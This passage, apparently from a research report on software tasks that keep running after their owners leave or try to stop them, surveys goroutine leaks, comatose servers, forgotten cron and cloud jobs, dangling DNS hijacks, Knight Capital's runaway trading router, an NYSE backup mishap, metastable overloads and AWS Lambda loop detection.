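Regular restarts can also hide leaks. In another Uber service, the number of blocked goroutines climbed into the tens of thousands over weekends and holidays in December 2023 and January 2024. On working days, engineers released new versions, which restarted the service and cleared the backlog.

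A cancel request can cause a leak. *Goroutine Leak Profiles* (Saioc, 2026) gives an example in which a function starts a worker, then waits for either the worker's result or a cancel. If the cancel comes first, the function returns. The worker doesn't receive the cancel, so it finishes its work and then waits forever to hand over a result that nobody will collect. The recommended fix is to give the channel that carries the result room for one message, so the worker can leave its result there and exit. This prevents the leak, but the worker still finishes its work after the cancel.

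Golf finds leaks with the help of Go's garbage collector, which frees memory a program can no longer reach. It starts with the goroutines that can run and works out which channels and locks they can reach. Any goroutine waiting on one of those might still wake up, so Golf adds it to this group and repeats the search until it finds no more. The remaining goroutines are leaks because they can never run again.

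Golf can therefore shut them down by force without the danger that made Java's developers give up `Thread.stop`, because they would never have done anything more. In a test where 10% of requests caused a leak, this cut the memory allocated for the program's data from 1,329 to 27 megabytes.

The method misses many leaks. When Saioc and colleagues ran the tests for 3,111 packages of Uber's code, Golf found 180 of the 357 distinct leaks that a more thorough tool, usable only in testing, had reported. Go 1.27, released in August 2026, made a leak detector based on the same idea generally available (Go, 2026). It reports stuck goroutines but does not remove them, and it can't identify those that are waiting for a file or a network connection. It also treats every running goroutine as healthy, so it won't report one that has ignored a cancel request and is still calculating.

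## How much computing is left running after its owner has gone?

The stuck goroutines at Uber disappeared whenever engineers released a new version of the service. Rented servers and scheduled jobs often aren't cleared out regularly like this, so they can last for years after everyone has forgotten them. Researchers have measured some of these leftovers, mainly idle servers and web addresses that refer to deleted cloud resources. The figures show what people left behind, but they provide almost no information about what kept running after somebody tried to stop it.

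### Servers that do nothing

In *New data supports finding that 30 percent of servers are ‘Comatose’*, Koomey and Taylor (2015) found that 30% of nearly 4,000 physical servers in North America had delivered no information or computing services for six months or more. They called these servers comatose. They left out servers that were still waiting to go into service.

Koomey and Taylor (2017), in *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux*, repeated the exercise with data from 2015. One of the five original facilities withdrew and seven new ones joined. The total rose to more than 16,000 physical servers, according to Koomey's *Our newest work on comatose/zombie servers, out this week*. The new data also covered 32,000 virtual machines, which are software versions of computers. One physical server can host several.

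| Machines | Year of data | Comatose |
|---|---|---|
| Servers in all five original facilities | 2014 | 30% |
| Servers in the four that stayed in the study | 2014 | 34% |
| Servers in the same four | 2015 | 8% |
| Servers in the seven new facilities | 2015 | 23% |
| Virtual machines | 2015 | about 30% |

The comatose share at those four facilities fell from 34% to 8% after their owners had seen how many of their servers were comatose. Some of the facilities had also added servers, which would lower the percentage even if nobody removed any, but this can't explain much of the fall. The comatose share across all 11 facilities in 2015 was about 20%, which means the four must have held only about a fifth of the 16,000 servers. That is about 3,200, not many more than the 3,000 or so they had in 2014.

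So most of these servers had probably kept running because nobody noticed them. The fall is weak evidence about escaped tasks, because Koomey and Taylor don't report how many servers the owners tried to shut down or whether any attempt failed. The remaining 8% could include servers the owners chose to keep and others that people forgot during the year.

All the data came from customers of TSO Logic, a company that sells software for making data centres more efficient. The figures may be too high, because companies with a lot of waste may be more likely to buy such software, or too low, because companies that never check their servers may have even more waste. The samples are also smaller than they look, because servers in the same facility tend to have the same managers. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that just under a fifth of servers were comatose at the facility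 that withdrew, compared with 34% at the other four. Koomey and Taylor advise caution until much larger samples are available.

In 2015 they nevertheless applied the 30% to a 2012 count of about 35 million servers and estimated that 10 million servers worldwide were comatose. They cited earlier estimates by McKinsey and the Uptime Institute, a data-centre research organisation, but both were of "up to" 30%, which is poor support for an average of 30%.

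A comatose server is also not quite the same as an abandoned task. A standby server that takes over when another one fails may do nothing for six months and still be needed, while many abandoned tasks do plenty of work. The 2017 study counts a server as active if it showed activity in at least 5% of 15-minute intervals, as comatose if it showed none, and as idle if it was in between. The shop owner's forgotten server still copies competitors' prices every night, though nobody uses them. It would count as idle if the job took an hour and as active if it took two, but never as comatose.

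The study's definition also contains an error. It puts six months at 5,760 intervals of 15 minutes, but that is only 60 days, and six months has about 17,500. If the software collected only 60 days of data, some of the "comatose" servers may have been running quarterly jobs.

The 30% figure suggests that companies forget virtual machines at least as often as physical ones, although many people in the industry expected virtual machines to solve the problem of idle servers by letting several users share the same hardware. About 10% of the physical servers meant to host virtual machines were also comatose, in some cases because they had no virtual machines on them.

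### Under-used machines in the cloud

More recent data from large clouds shows under-use more clearly than abandonment. *The SAP Cloud Infrastructure Dataset* (Uhlig, Braun and Wählisch, 2025) covers about 48,000 virtual machines in one region of the cloud run by SAP, a business-software company, over 30 days from the end of July 2024. More than 80% of the machines used less than 70% of the resources SAP had given them. This was mainly due to unused processor capacity, since only about 38% used less than 70% of their memory.

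A machine that is little used may still be essential. A payroll system, for example, may need most of its processors on only one day a month. Age is not a reliable sign of abandonment either. The machines that Uhlig and colleagues studied had existed for anywhere from a few minutes to several years, and some of the long-lived types had the large memories that SAP's databases need. Companies are likely to keep their main databases running for years because they still need them.

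Another measurement comes from computational notebooks, which let a programmer write code on a web page and run it in small pieces on a remote machine. *NotebookOS* (Carver, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed records from Adobe for June to August 2021. Adobe reserved GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, for the whole of each notebook session. The reserved GPUs were idle more than 81% of the time, and nearly 70% of them were never used during the session.

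Some of those sessions were probably abandoned. According to Carver and colleagues, many notebook users don't bother to end a session and leave it idling until the provider takes the resources back. But a user who is working steadily also leaves a GPU idle much of the time. Half of the training tasks at Adobe took two minutes or less, and the median gap between the start of one task and the next was five minutes. Someone who ran a two-minute task every five minutes would leave the GPU idle three-fifths of the time while they read and edited code. The records don't show which idle sessions belonged to users like this and which had been abandoned.

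The Adobe data is five years old, but papers still rely on the same 81% figure, including *LooseLeaf* (2026), which is about sharing GPUs among notebooks. Neither Adobe's records nor SAP's show whether anyone still wanted the machines. Koomey and Taylor's figures are even older, but they are closer to a count of abandoned machines.

### Scheduled jobs that outlast their authors

A scheduled job can go on for years even though none of its processes lasts more than a few minutes. On Unix, the usual scheduler is cron, a background program that starts when the machine starts. It reads a table in which each line gives a timetable and a command, such as:

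```
0 2 * * * /home/ana/report.sh
```

The five fields before the command stand for the minute, the hour, the day of the month, the month and the day of the week, and an asterisk matches any value. Cron checks the table every minute. At 2:00 each night this line matches, and cron starts a new process to run Ana's script. The process ends when the report is ready, but the line stays in the table.

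If an administrator kills the script at 2:05, cron will start it again at 2:00 the next night because the job's line is still in the table. Deleting the line prevents future runs but does not end one already in progress. To stop the job completely, the administrator has to delete the line and then kill any current run.

If the administrator meant to end the nightly report for good, the job escaped when cron started it again. But if they only wanted to end a stuck run, the stop command worked.

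Logging out doesn't stop Ana's job, because cron starts the script outside her login session. For the same reason, the systemd setting that ends leftover processes at logout won't affect it. Cron also can't detect that Ana has left the firm. Somebody may disable her account when she goes, but whether that stops her jobs depends on how the account is disabled and which version of cron the machine has.

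A survey of running processes will miss most short scheduled jobs. A single check at a random time has about a 0.07% chance (1 in 1,440) of finding a job that runs for one minute each night. To count such jobs, an administrator has to read the schedule tables for every user on every machine.

Some online platforms do more than cron to limit forgotten jobs. GitHub runs automated jobs called workflows, which can follow a schedule written in cron's format. According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, GitHub disables scheduled workflows in a public repository (a code project anyone can read) after 60 days without activity. When someone copies a public repository, the copy's schedules are off by default, as GitHub's *Disabling and enabling a workflow* explains. Both rules are for public repositories, and many companies keep their code in private ones.

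GitHub links each scheduled workflow to a user account, and the workflow keeps running after that user is removed from the organisation, as long as the account is still active. People often keep their GitHub accounts when they change jobs. GitHub sends notifications about a scheduled workflow to whoever last changed its schedule, so a warning that a job is failing may go to someone who no longer works there.

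GitHub's rule seems to have been stricter in the past. In a GitHub discussion, *Scheduled actions in an enterprise*, a user planning nightly workflows for 1,000 to 2,000 repositories had read in GitHub's documentation that a workflow would stop running on schedule once the person who last set its schedule had left the organisation. The user wrote that having someone re-enable the workflows was not viable for a company that size. A rule that ties jobs to their authors stops forgotten jobs, but also ones the rest of the company still needs.

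The 60-day rule has a similar problem, because a finished project may still need its nightly job. *How to prevent GitHub from suspending your cronjob based triggers*, by gautamkrishnar, offers a tool that keeps such schedules enabled. If a developer installs the tool and later forgets about the job, the 60-day rule will no longer stop it.

Microsoft's Power Automate lets office workers set up automated jobs, called flows, with little or no programming. Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization* defines an orphaned flow as one that no longer has a valid owner, which differs from the meaning of "orphan process" in Unix. An orphaned flow can fail if it connects to other services through the departed employee's account.

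According to Microsoft's *Power Automate licensing FAQ*, when a flow's owner has left, Microsoft slows the flow down, notifies all of its owners, and turns it off after 14 days if nobody acts. If the person who left was the only owner, that notice may not reach anyone who can respond. Microsoft's *When premium flows are subject to license enforcement*, which seems to be an older page, gives a much longer timetable for flows that need a paid licence. Under that timetable, Microsoft emails the administrators and may suspend the flow 180 days later. Most of Microsoft's advice is about keeping the flow running, for example by giving it a new owner or its own licence.

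Microsoft also publishes a script that lists every flow with no owner or co-owner left in the company's directory. It can find jobs that a test for inactivity would miss. A post in a Microsoft user forum, *What's the limitation on a free Microsoft power automate account?*, describes an inactivity rule that turned off flows on free and some other plans if nothing had triggered them for 90 days. That rule would not turn off a flow that runs every night, even if nobody had read its output for years. But the script won't list a flow whose owner still works at the company and has forgotten it.

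### Requests for things that no longer exist

In other cases somebody shuts down a service, but other machines keep using its address. In November 2024 the security company watchTowr started looking for abandoned "buckets", which are named storage spaces for files in Amazon's S3 service. watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later* describes one that a large antivirus company had apparently used to send updates to customers' Linux machines. The bucket was still receiving a huge number of requests from the software that Ubuntu, a version of Linux, uses to install updates, and at least some were for a release from 2016.

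The update checks had outlived the service they depended on. The owners of those machines may well have still wanted updates, and there is no sign they had tried to stop the checks, so these were not escaped tasks. Before watchTowr took over the bucket's name, each check would have received an error indicating that the bucket did not exist. Update software will usually try again later, since such an error is not a command to stop.

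In total, watchTowr found about 150 abandoned buckets and registered their names. Over two months it received more than 8 million requests for files in them, probably from far fewer machines. A machine that checks for updates once an hour makes about 1,460 requests in two months, so around 5,500 such machines could have made all 8 million.

The requests came from the networks of armed forces, banks, universities, large companies and government agencies, including NASA. They were for software updates, ready-to-run programs, code that websites load for their visitors, and templates for setting up cloud systems. watchTowr recorded the requests, but a criminal could have answered them with malicious files. A 2012 security notice on the website of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, still linked to a software patch that had been stored in one of the abandoned buckets. CISA has since removed the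 link, and Amazon took over all of the buckets so that nobody else could use them. Because watchTowr looked for buckets connected to governments, large companies and major software projects, a typical abandoned bucket probably gets far fewer requests.

A web address can also outlast the server it points to. Browsers use records in the Domain Name System (DNS) to find which machine to contact for a given name. Suppose a company rents a cloud server for a summer sale and adds a DNS record that sends visitors to it. In autumn it deletes the server but forgets the record, which is then called "dangling". At first, visitors get an error. But if the cloud provider lets another customer take the old server's name, visitors will reach that customer's website while their browsers still show the company's address.

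In this example the company's stop command worked, since the server is gone. The failure is at the fifth point, where a task ends but leaves behind something that others still act on.

Earlier researchers had counted dangling records, and one group found more than 700,000 web domains that pointed to unused cloud addresses. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks*, Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues (2024) studied how often attackers exploited such records. In January 2020 they began monitoring 1.5 million names that pointed to cloud resources and belonged to governments, universities, large companies and popular websites, and over three years the list grew to 3.1 million.

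The researchers regularly saved copies of the websites at these names and compared them. Most changes to a website are legitimate, so they looked for groups of sites on which the same new content appeared within a short period. They inspected the content by hand and used its features, such as typical keywords, to create a signature to search for on other sites. They also checked that the sites in a group had different owners and names registered through different companies, since a single owner might have good reason to change many sites at once.

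Researchers found 20,904 hijacks across 12 cloud platforms. Attackers had hijacked at least one domain name at 31% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. About 75% of the pages the researchers collected used the hijacked address's good reputation to raise the search ranking of other pages, many of them for gambling.

Many of the hijacks ended within 15 days, but more than a third lasted longer than 65 days, and some lasted over a year. Frieß and colleagues measured each hijack from the first page they recognised as malicious until the owner corrected the DNS record. The record had been wrong for longer, since it was already dangling when the attacker found it.

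The number of hijacks equals about 0.7% of the names on the final list. This isn't the share of dangling records that attackers take over, because many of the listed names still pointed to working resources. The method also misses any attacker who took over a name without publishing content the researchers could recognise.

All the hijacks found involved a resource whose name the customer could choose. None involved a numerical internet address, even though earlier studies had found hundreds of thousands of dangling records that pointed to one. Providers assign numerical addresses at random, so an attacker can't request a particular one. The number of dangling records was therefore a poor guide to how many would cause harm. Providers could prevent most of these hijacks by giving resources random names, even if customers go on forgetting their records.

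### Why nobody cleans up

To stop a task, someone first has to know that it exists and find a person who can say whether it is still needed. Many companies don't know how many servers they have, according to Koomey and Taylor. When a US Treasury inspector asked the Internal Revenue Service for the contracts behind its 67 cloud applications, the procurement office could produce only 24, as Accounting Today's *TIGTA* reported. The office spent two months looking for the rest, then gave up because it lacked the resources to continue. An agency that can't find the contract for an application may also have trouble finding out who is responsible for it, although all 67 applications may have been in use and had someone in charge.

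The person who forgets a resource rarely pays for it. In 2012, participants in a clean-up organised by the Uptime Institute identified about 20,000 comatose servers. Switching them off saved about 5 megawatts for the servers and another 4 for cooling and other equipment, according to Koomey and Taylor. That works out at 450 watts per server, or about $400 a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and about $8 million a year for all 20,000. A dangling DNS record, by contrast, costs its owner almost nothing until somebody misuses it.

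The bill can be much larger in the cloud, and the user may still not pay it. Adobe's notebook service cost about $18.3 million a month for roughly 3,000 rented machines, or about $6,100 per machine. An engineer who leaves a notebook open over a long weekend saves a little effort, and Adobe pays for the idle time. ITPro's *Businesses continue trend of wasting money on unused cloud resources* covers a survey by the software company HashiCorp and the research firm Forrester, in which one cause of waste was "temporary" resources that nobody ever shuts down. HashiCorp sells tools for managing cloud resources, so it has an interest in showing that companies waste them.

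Administrators may also leave a resource running because they are afraid of switching off something important. Koomey and Taylor warn that low processor and memory use is not enough to show that a server is unused, so an administrator also needs to know whether any users or other systems still send it work. Asking people doesn't always show whether something is still needed. *“Hidden” SharePoint Flows (and more) on Power Platform. Do we clean it?*, a blog post by a Power Automate administrator, describes the replies to a planned clean-up. Some people begged the administrator not to delete a flow because it was critical to their work, while others had no idea what the message was about. One of the puzzled replies was about a reminder flow that no person had written, because it came with a ready-made template for tracking work.

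This fear can be reasonable for the administrator but expensive for the company. Suppose a server costs $400 a year to run, and there is a 1% chance that it does something important and that losing it would cost the company $20,000. Switching it off saves $400 and carries an expected loss of $200, so the company should do it. But the administrator will get the blame if the server turns out to be important, and probably no credit for saving $400. Leaving the server on also requires no decision, unless the company has set it to expire automatically. The case for switching it off is stronger if intruders could use it to get into the network, which is a real risk because a forgotten server is unlikely to have the latest security patches.

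The decision is easier if the administrator can undo it. GitHub lets users disable a workflow without deleting its file, and cloud providers let customers switch off a rented machine and keep its data. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) distinguishes "stopping" a cloud machine, which lets the customer start it again later, from "terminating" it, which deletes everything on it. An administrator who is unsure about a machine can therefore stop it, wait a few months to see whether anyone complains, and then terminate it. But the provider still charges a small amount for the stopped machine's disk, and someone has to remember to terminate it.

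## Why could trading programs and automated loops not be stopped in time?

A company can take months to decide what to do about a forgotten server that costs $400 a year, but it may have only minutes to stop a faulty trading program. In that time, its staff have to notice the fault, identify the program causing it, and find a way to stop it that doesn't make things worse. Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, failed to do this on 1 August 2012, and 45 minutes of faulty trading cost it more than $460 million.

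### How Knight's router lost count

The fullest public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight's order router, SMARS, received "parent" orders and filled them by sending "child" orders to stock exchanges. For a parent order to buy 1,000 shares, for example, it might send four child orders for 250 shares each. A router like this has to count the shares it has traded so that it stops when the parent order is full.

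The fault took nine years to develop:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature of the router called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted completed trades to an earlier point in the router's code. From then on, Power Peg would not stop when a parent order was full. Nobody tested it again, so nobody found out.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on.
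4. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages. A technician missed one of them, and no second person checked the work.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders however many shares Knight had already traded. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to over 4 million trades, about 19,000 for each parent order and nearly 1,500 a second. The trades involved more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks.

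Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute of faulty trading. This average is only a rough guide to what an earlier stop would have saved, because the loss also depended on the prices Knight got when it later closed these positions.

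Another part of Knight's order system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but it did not send this information to the router. The failure resembles the missing cancels in Sethi and colleagues' study, where software had a reason to stop a task but no code to signal the task to stop.

### Why nobody switched the router off

Knight's staff had a chance to prevent the whole episode before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

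After the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the firm's systems could not match to an unfilled order. The account had a $2 million limit. Knight was building up unwanted positions at an average of about $148 million a minute, which would have taken the account past its limit in about a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to the router, so exceeding it did not block any orders.

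The firm's main monitoring tool also gave little help. It showed positions only after trades had happened, did not display the limits, and sent no automatic alerts. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate. Since the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where new ones were coming from.

Knight had no procedure for an incident like this and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router went on trading. Disconnecting the router, which normally handled about 1% of all trading in listed US shares, would have delayed customers' genuine orders. That delay seems minor compared with losing $10 million a minute, but the staff did not have that figure at the time.

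One of their attempts to fix the problem made it worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, presumably because they suspected it was the cause. This let further parent orders trigger Power Peg on those servers too.

Whether this was an escaped task depends on whether removing the code counts as a stop command. Staff removed it to end the faulty orders, but the orders continued. The SEC does not describe any failed attempt to shut down or disconnect the router. For most of the 45 minutes, the trading seems to have continued because nobody had given an instruction that could end it. Knight is therefore weak evidence that programs keep running after a proper shutdown command, and much stronger evidence of how much damage a program can do before anyone sends one.

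Knight already had automatic shutdown in one part of the firm, where certain trading strategies stopped when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data from a weekend disaster-recovery drill to generate automatic price quotes on Monday morning. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. This was a failure at the fifth point in the list of ways stopping can go wrong, because a live system was still acting on the drill's test data after the drill had ended.

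In response, Knight restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a test-data check to the drill's checklist. The SEC criticised the firm for not asking whether its other systems also needed better protection against erroneous orders.

### A shutdown command sent to the wrong system

In January 2023 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) failed to open trading properly in most of its listed shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026), staff tried to shut down a backup system but ran the commands against the wrong system. They also found and stopped the backup several hours before the market opened. This differs from BNN Bloomberg's *NYSE Mayhem Traced to a Staffer Who Left a Backup System Running*, which attributed the trouble to the backup still being on when the market opened.

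The exchange has a main trading system and a backup in a separate data centre. On the evening of 23 January, staff started the backup for planned maintenance. They later ran the shutdown commands against the main system, which was already off, so the backup stayed on.

An automatic check of the backup failed at around 11:00 pm, partly because the maintenance was incomplete and partly because the backup was running. Staff thought the unfinished maintenance was the only reason and marked the check as resolved without investigating further.

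The main system started at 12:19 am, so it and the backup were now both running. Each tried to connect to the service that combines prices from all the US exchanges. The backup connected first for 2,824 of the 3,421 securities listed on the exchange, and sent a quote for each with a price and quantity of zero. These quotes were left over from the overnight maintenance, and a proper shutdown would have discarded them.

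Staff noticed that both systems were active, and at 1:48 am they shut down the backup and restarted the main system. But the zero quotes had already reached a third system, which recorded that the exchange had quoted those securities that day. The restarted main system received this record and treated the opening auctions for all 2,824 securities as already done.

The exchange therefore began ordinary trading in these securities at 9:30 am without the auction that normally sets an opening price. Trading in 84 of them paused almost immediately. At 9:48 the exchange announced that all its systems were operational. Its staff did not discover the missing auctions until about 10:09. More than 4,000 trades were later undone, and the exchange paid over $5.77 million to members who claimed for losses. In 2026 the SEC imposed a $9 million penalty.

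The evening shutdown failed at the second point because the command never reached the backup. The backup had escaped, and it ran for more than two hours after the maintenance period ended. The 1:48 am shutdown stopped it but failed at the fifth point, because another system was still using its quotes. Anyone relying on the early press report would probably have classified the case as an abandoned task. "Left running" can describe a machine that nobody tried to stop or one that somebody tried and failed to stop, so counts based on news reports may understate the number of escapes.

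The exchange now requires a second approval before anyone can mark a failed check as resolved, and it confirms during start-up that the backup is off. The main system also keeps its own record of which auctions have taken place. That record protects the exchange even if someone leaves the backup on again, because the system can no longer treat stray quotes as an auction.

### What the trading rules require

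The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, was already in force when Knight's router failed. It requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. The rule relies mainly on limits that work without anyone noticing a problem, and it does not specifically require a kill switch. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule, and it paid $12 million.

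The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that uses trading algorithms to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, on any or all of the markets it uses. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. Before using an algorithm, it must set limits on the price, value and number of its orders. Every year it must test whether its systems and controls, including the kill function, can cope with twice the heaviest traffic of the previous six months.

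Large firms often have several trading systems with no common control panel. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explained in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm does not need one button that covers everything. The kill function can combine switches and procedures, but a single decision must be enough to withdraw all or any part of the firm's orders.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have a kill function too, for use when a member asks for help because it can't delete its own orders, when there are erroneous duplicate orders, or when the exchange or a regulator has suspended trading. An exchange can therefore cancel a firm's orders even if the firm's own software has stopped responding.

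These rules still leave national regulators some room to interpret them. In February 2026, ESMA (2026) published a briefing for the regulators on areas where their supervision had differed, including testing and the controls that check orders before they reach the market.

A European kill function might have helped Knight less than its name suggests. It cancels orders that are still waiting, but Knight's router was completing nearly 1,500 trades a second, and cancelling orders would not have reversed those trades or stopped the router from sending more. Knight would also have had to switch off the router, a step the EU regulation covers separately, and somebody would have had to decide to do both. The duty to know which algorithm sent each order would probably have helped more, because Knight's staff lost time looking for the source.

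An automatic limit could have stopped the router much sooner if it had covered the right orders. Knight had an automatic control that kept orders within 9.5% of the market price, but it did not apply to orders that Knight received before the market opened and meant for the opening auction. All 212 parent orders were of this kind.

### Overloads that outlast their cause

Knight's faulty orders all came from one router, which staff could in principle have switched off. Other failures come from a loop between many programs, each working as designed. Suppose an online service slows down for a few seconds. The programs waiting for its answers reach their time limits and send their requests again. The service must now handle these repeats as well as new requests, so it slows further and more programs retry. The overload can continue long after the original cause has gone. Engineers call this a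 metastable failure.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. In such a failure, a loop keeps a system overloaded after a temporary trigger has passed. The researchers found 21 of the cases by searching hundreds of public incident reports for such triggers and loops, and for typical remedies such as turning away traffic. The other case came from Twitter, where some of them worked. At least four of the 15 major outages in a decade at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, were metastable failures.

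Retries kept the overload going in more than half of the published cases. Reported outages most commonly lasted four to ten hours, though one at IBM lasted more than three days. Engineers' mistakes and hidden bugs accounted for about 45% of the triggers.

The sample leans towards serious outages because companies seldom publish reports on minor ones. Many reports also lacked detail, and Huang and colleagues marked some cases as only plausible. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), a paper by employees of a large cloud company, calls these failures rare and states that existing protections prevent or limit the vast majority of faults. The two papers are compatible, since a rare kind of failure can still cause a large share of the worst outages.

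Huang and colleagues also worked out when a system is safe, meaning that it will always recover once the trigger has gone. In a simplified version of their formula, a system is safe if its normal load is below *C*/*w*, where *C* is the number of requests it can handle each second and *w* is the largest factor by which retries can multiply the load. For example, if programs retry a failed request at most twice, each request can become at most three, so *w* is 3. A service that can handle 300 requests a second is then safe if it normally receives fewer than 100. If there is no limit on retries, no load is safe. The full formula also allows for loops that reduce the system's capacity.

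Companies often run their systems above the safe level, because leaving two-thirds of the capacity unused is expensive. Whether such a system recovers can depend on very small differences. Huang and colleagues tested this on a MongoDB database with three copies of the data. Programs waited three seconds for an answer and retried up to four times. The researchers briefly cut the processing power of the main copy, then restored it:

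| Cut in processing power | Length of cut | Normal requests per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | about 6,200 | recovered |
| 80% | 9 seconds | about 6,200 | recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | about 6,200 | stayed overloaded |
| 80% | 10 seconds | about 4,200 | recovered |

In the run that stayed overloaded, attempted requests rose to about 20,000 a second, while successful ones fell by about 90%, to 600. The database regained full processing power after ten seconds but still had not recovered when the test ended several minutes later. The difference between a short slowdown and a lasting failure was one second, too little time for a human operator to act reliably.

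To end a metastable failure, engineers usually have to reduce the load, often by rejecting requests, or restart machines to clear their queues. It is hard to know how much traffic to reject. At Twitter, a test with heavy traffic overloaded one service, and operators began to cut the traffic about 35 minutes after the peak. The share of successful requests kept falling even after traffic returned to its pre-test level. A backlog of requests was filling the memory, and freeing memory slowed the service further. The service recovered only after the operators restarted it.

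A wrong diagnosis can make the next failure worse, much as Knight's staff made theirs worse by removing the new code. After its SimpleDB database had an outage in 2014, AWS decided that servers should keep retrying instead of giving up. About a year later, persistent retries helped prolong an outage of DynamoDB, another AWS database. The music service Spotify added detailed logging after one such failure to find its cause. In a later outage, the logging made each retry take more work and added to the overload.

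Much of the work in these loops is closer to abandoned than to escaped. When a program stops waiting and resends its request, it no longer needs an answer to the earlier copy, but the server may still spend time on that copy unless the program cancels it. Fixing the trigger doesn't cancel these requests, so they don't count as escaped if they continue after the fix. The Twitter case comes closer to an escape because the overload continued after the operators had acted against it directly.

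### Amazon's outage of October 2025

A more recent outage shows how long engineers can need to break such a loop. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how the failure began on 19 October 2025 with a program that was applying an out-of-date plan. Several copies of this program update the DNS records that tell other software where to find DynamoDB. The failure took four steps:

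1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. A second copy installed a much newer plan.
3. The delayed copy, which did not repeat its check, overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second copy's clean-up routine deleted the old plan because it was out of date, and this removed all the addresses for DynamoDB in that region.

By the third step, the delayed copy had briefly become an abandoned task, doing work that nobody needed and nobody had tried to stop. It helped cause an outage that lasted more than 14 hours.

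Software lost contact with DynamoDB at 11:48 pm Pacific time, and engineers had restored the addresses by 2:25 am. But the system that manages AWS's physical servers did not recover. It holds a lease on each server, which it renews every few minutes with a check that depends on DynamoDB. Many leases expired while the database was unreachable. The system then tried to replace them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before finishing, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue.

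So many leases had expired that replacing them itself caused an overload. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it fits Huang and colleagues' definition of a metastable failure.

AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this state. Its engineers tried several measures before they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines at 4:14 am. This cleared the queues, and by 5:28 am the system had a lease on every server. The loop had continued for about three hours after the database problem that triggered it was fixed, slightly longer than the database problem itself had lasted. Virtual machines already running were not affected, but customers could not start new ones normally until 1:50 pm.

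Later that morning, trouble came from another automatic system, which checks the machines that distribute network traffic and takes unhealthy ones out of use. Some new machines did not yet have working network connections, so the checks alternated between failure and success, and the system kept removing healthy equipment. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 am. Almost three hours later, at 9:36 am, engineers switched off the automatic removal, which resolved the connection errors.

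### Cloud functions that call themselves

A loop can also form when a program's output starts the same program again. AWS's Lambda service runs a customer's code, called a function, whenever a chosen event occurs. Suppose a function runs each time a new photo appears in a storage bucket, and it saves a smaller copy in the same bucket. The copy counts as a new photo, so it starts the function again. Each run ends within a second or so, but the loop continues, and AWS charges the customer for every run.

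Killing a run that has already saved its copy is unlikely to help, because the next run will start anyway. The owner has to prevent new runs from starting. AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops* recommends disabling the trigger or setting the limit on simultaneous runs to zero.

AWS (2023) introduced automatic detection of these loops in July 2023. Lambda attaches a counter to each event that goes up each time the event leads to another run of the function. After about 16 runs in one chain, Lambda blocks the next run. The protection is on by default, and AWS (2026) extended it to all its commercial regions in August 2026.

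A simple loop that stops after 16 runs costs almost nothing. But if every run starts two more, there could be 65,535 runs before Lambda blocks them all, assuming it counts each branch separately. That could be expensive if each run does a lot of work, though still far better than a loop with no limit.

The detection covers loops that pass through Lambda itself, Amazon's S3 storage and two of its messaging services. It misses loops that pass through other services, such as DynamoDB, or that involve functions using an old version of AWS's programming tools. For these cases AWS recommends alarms for unusual activity or spending, but an alarm only notifies the customer, who still has to stop the loop.

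Blocking a run does not always remove the event that caused it. If the event came from a message queue, the queue may deliver it again, and Lambda will block it again, until the message reaches the queue's limit on delivery attempts. AWS's e-mail about a blocked loop can take up to three and a half hours to arrive. This delay matters less than the unread e-mails did at Knight, because Lambda has already stopped the loop when the warning is sent.

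Some customers create loops on purpose, for example to work through a long list in stages. Both deliberate and accidental loops can reach 16 runs, so AWS lets customers turn off the detection for a particular function. If a later bug keeps that function's loop from ending, Lambda will no longer stop it.

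## How long do self-copying programs survive a stop signal?

AWS can block a Lambda loop because every run passes through its platform. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network, may be running on thousands of machines with different owners, so no one company can switch off every copy. An experimental worm at Xerox ended as soon as its creators sent a stop command, but Mozi, which infects home routers and cameras, was still active on about 12,500 devices a day in 2025, two years after somebody sent it a kill switch.

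### A worm whose hosts had agreed to run it

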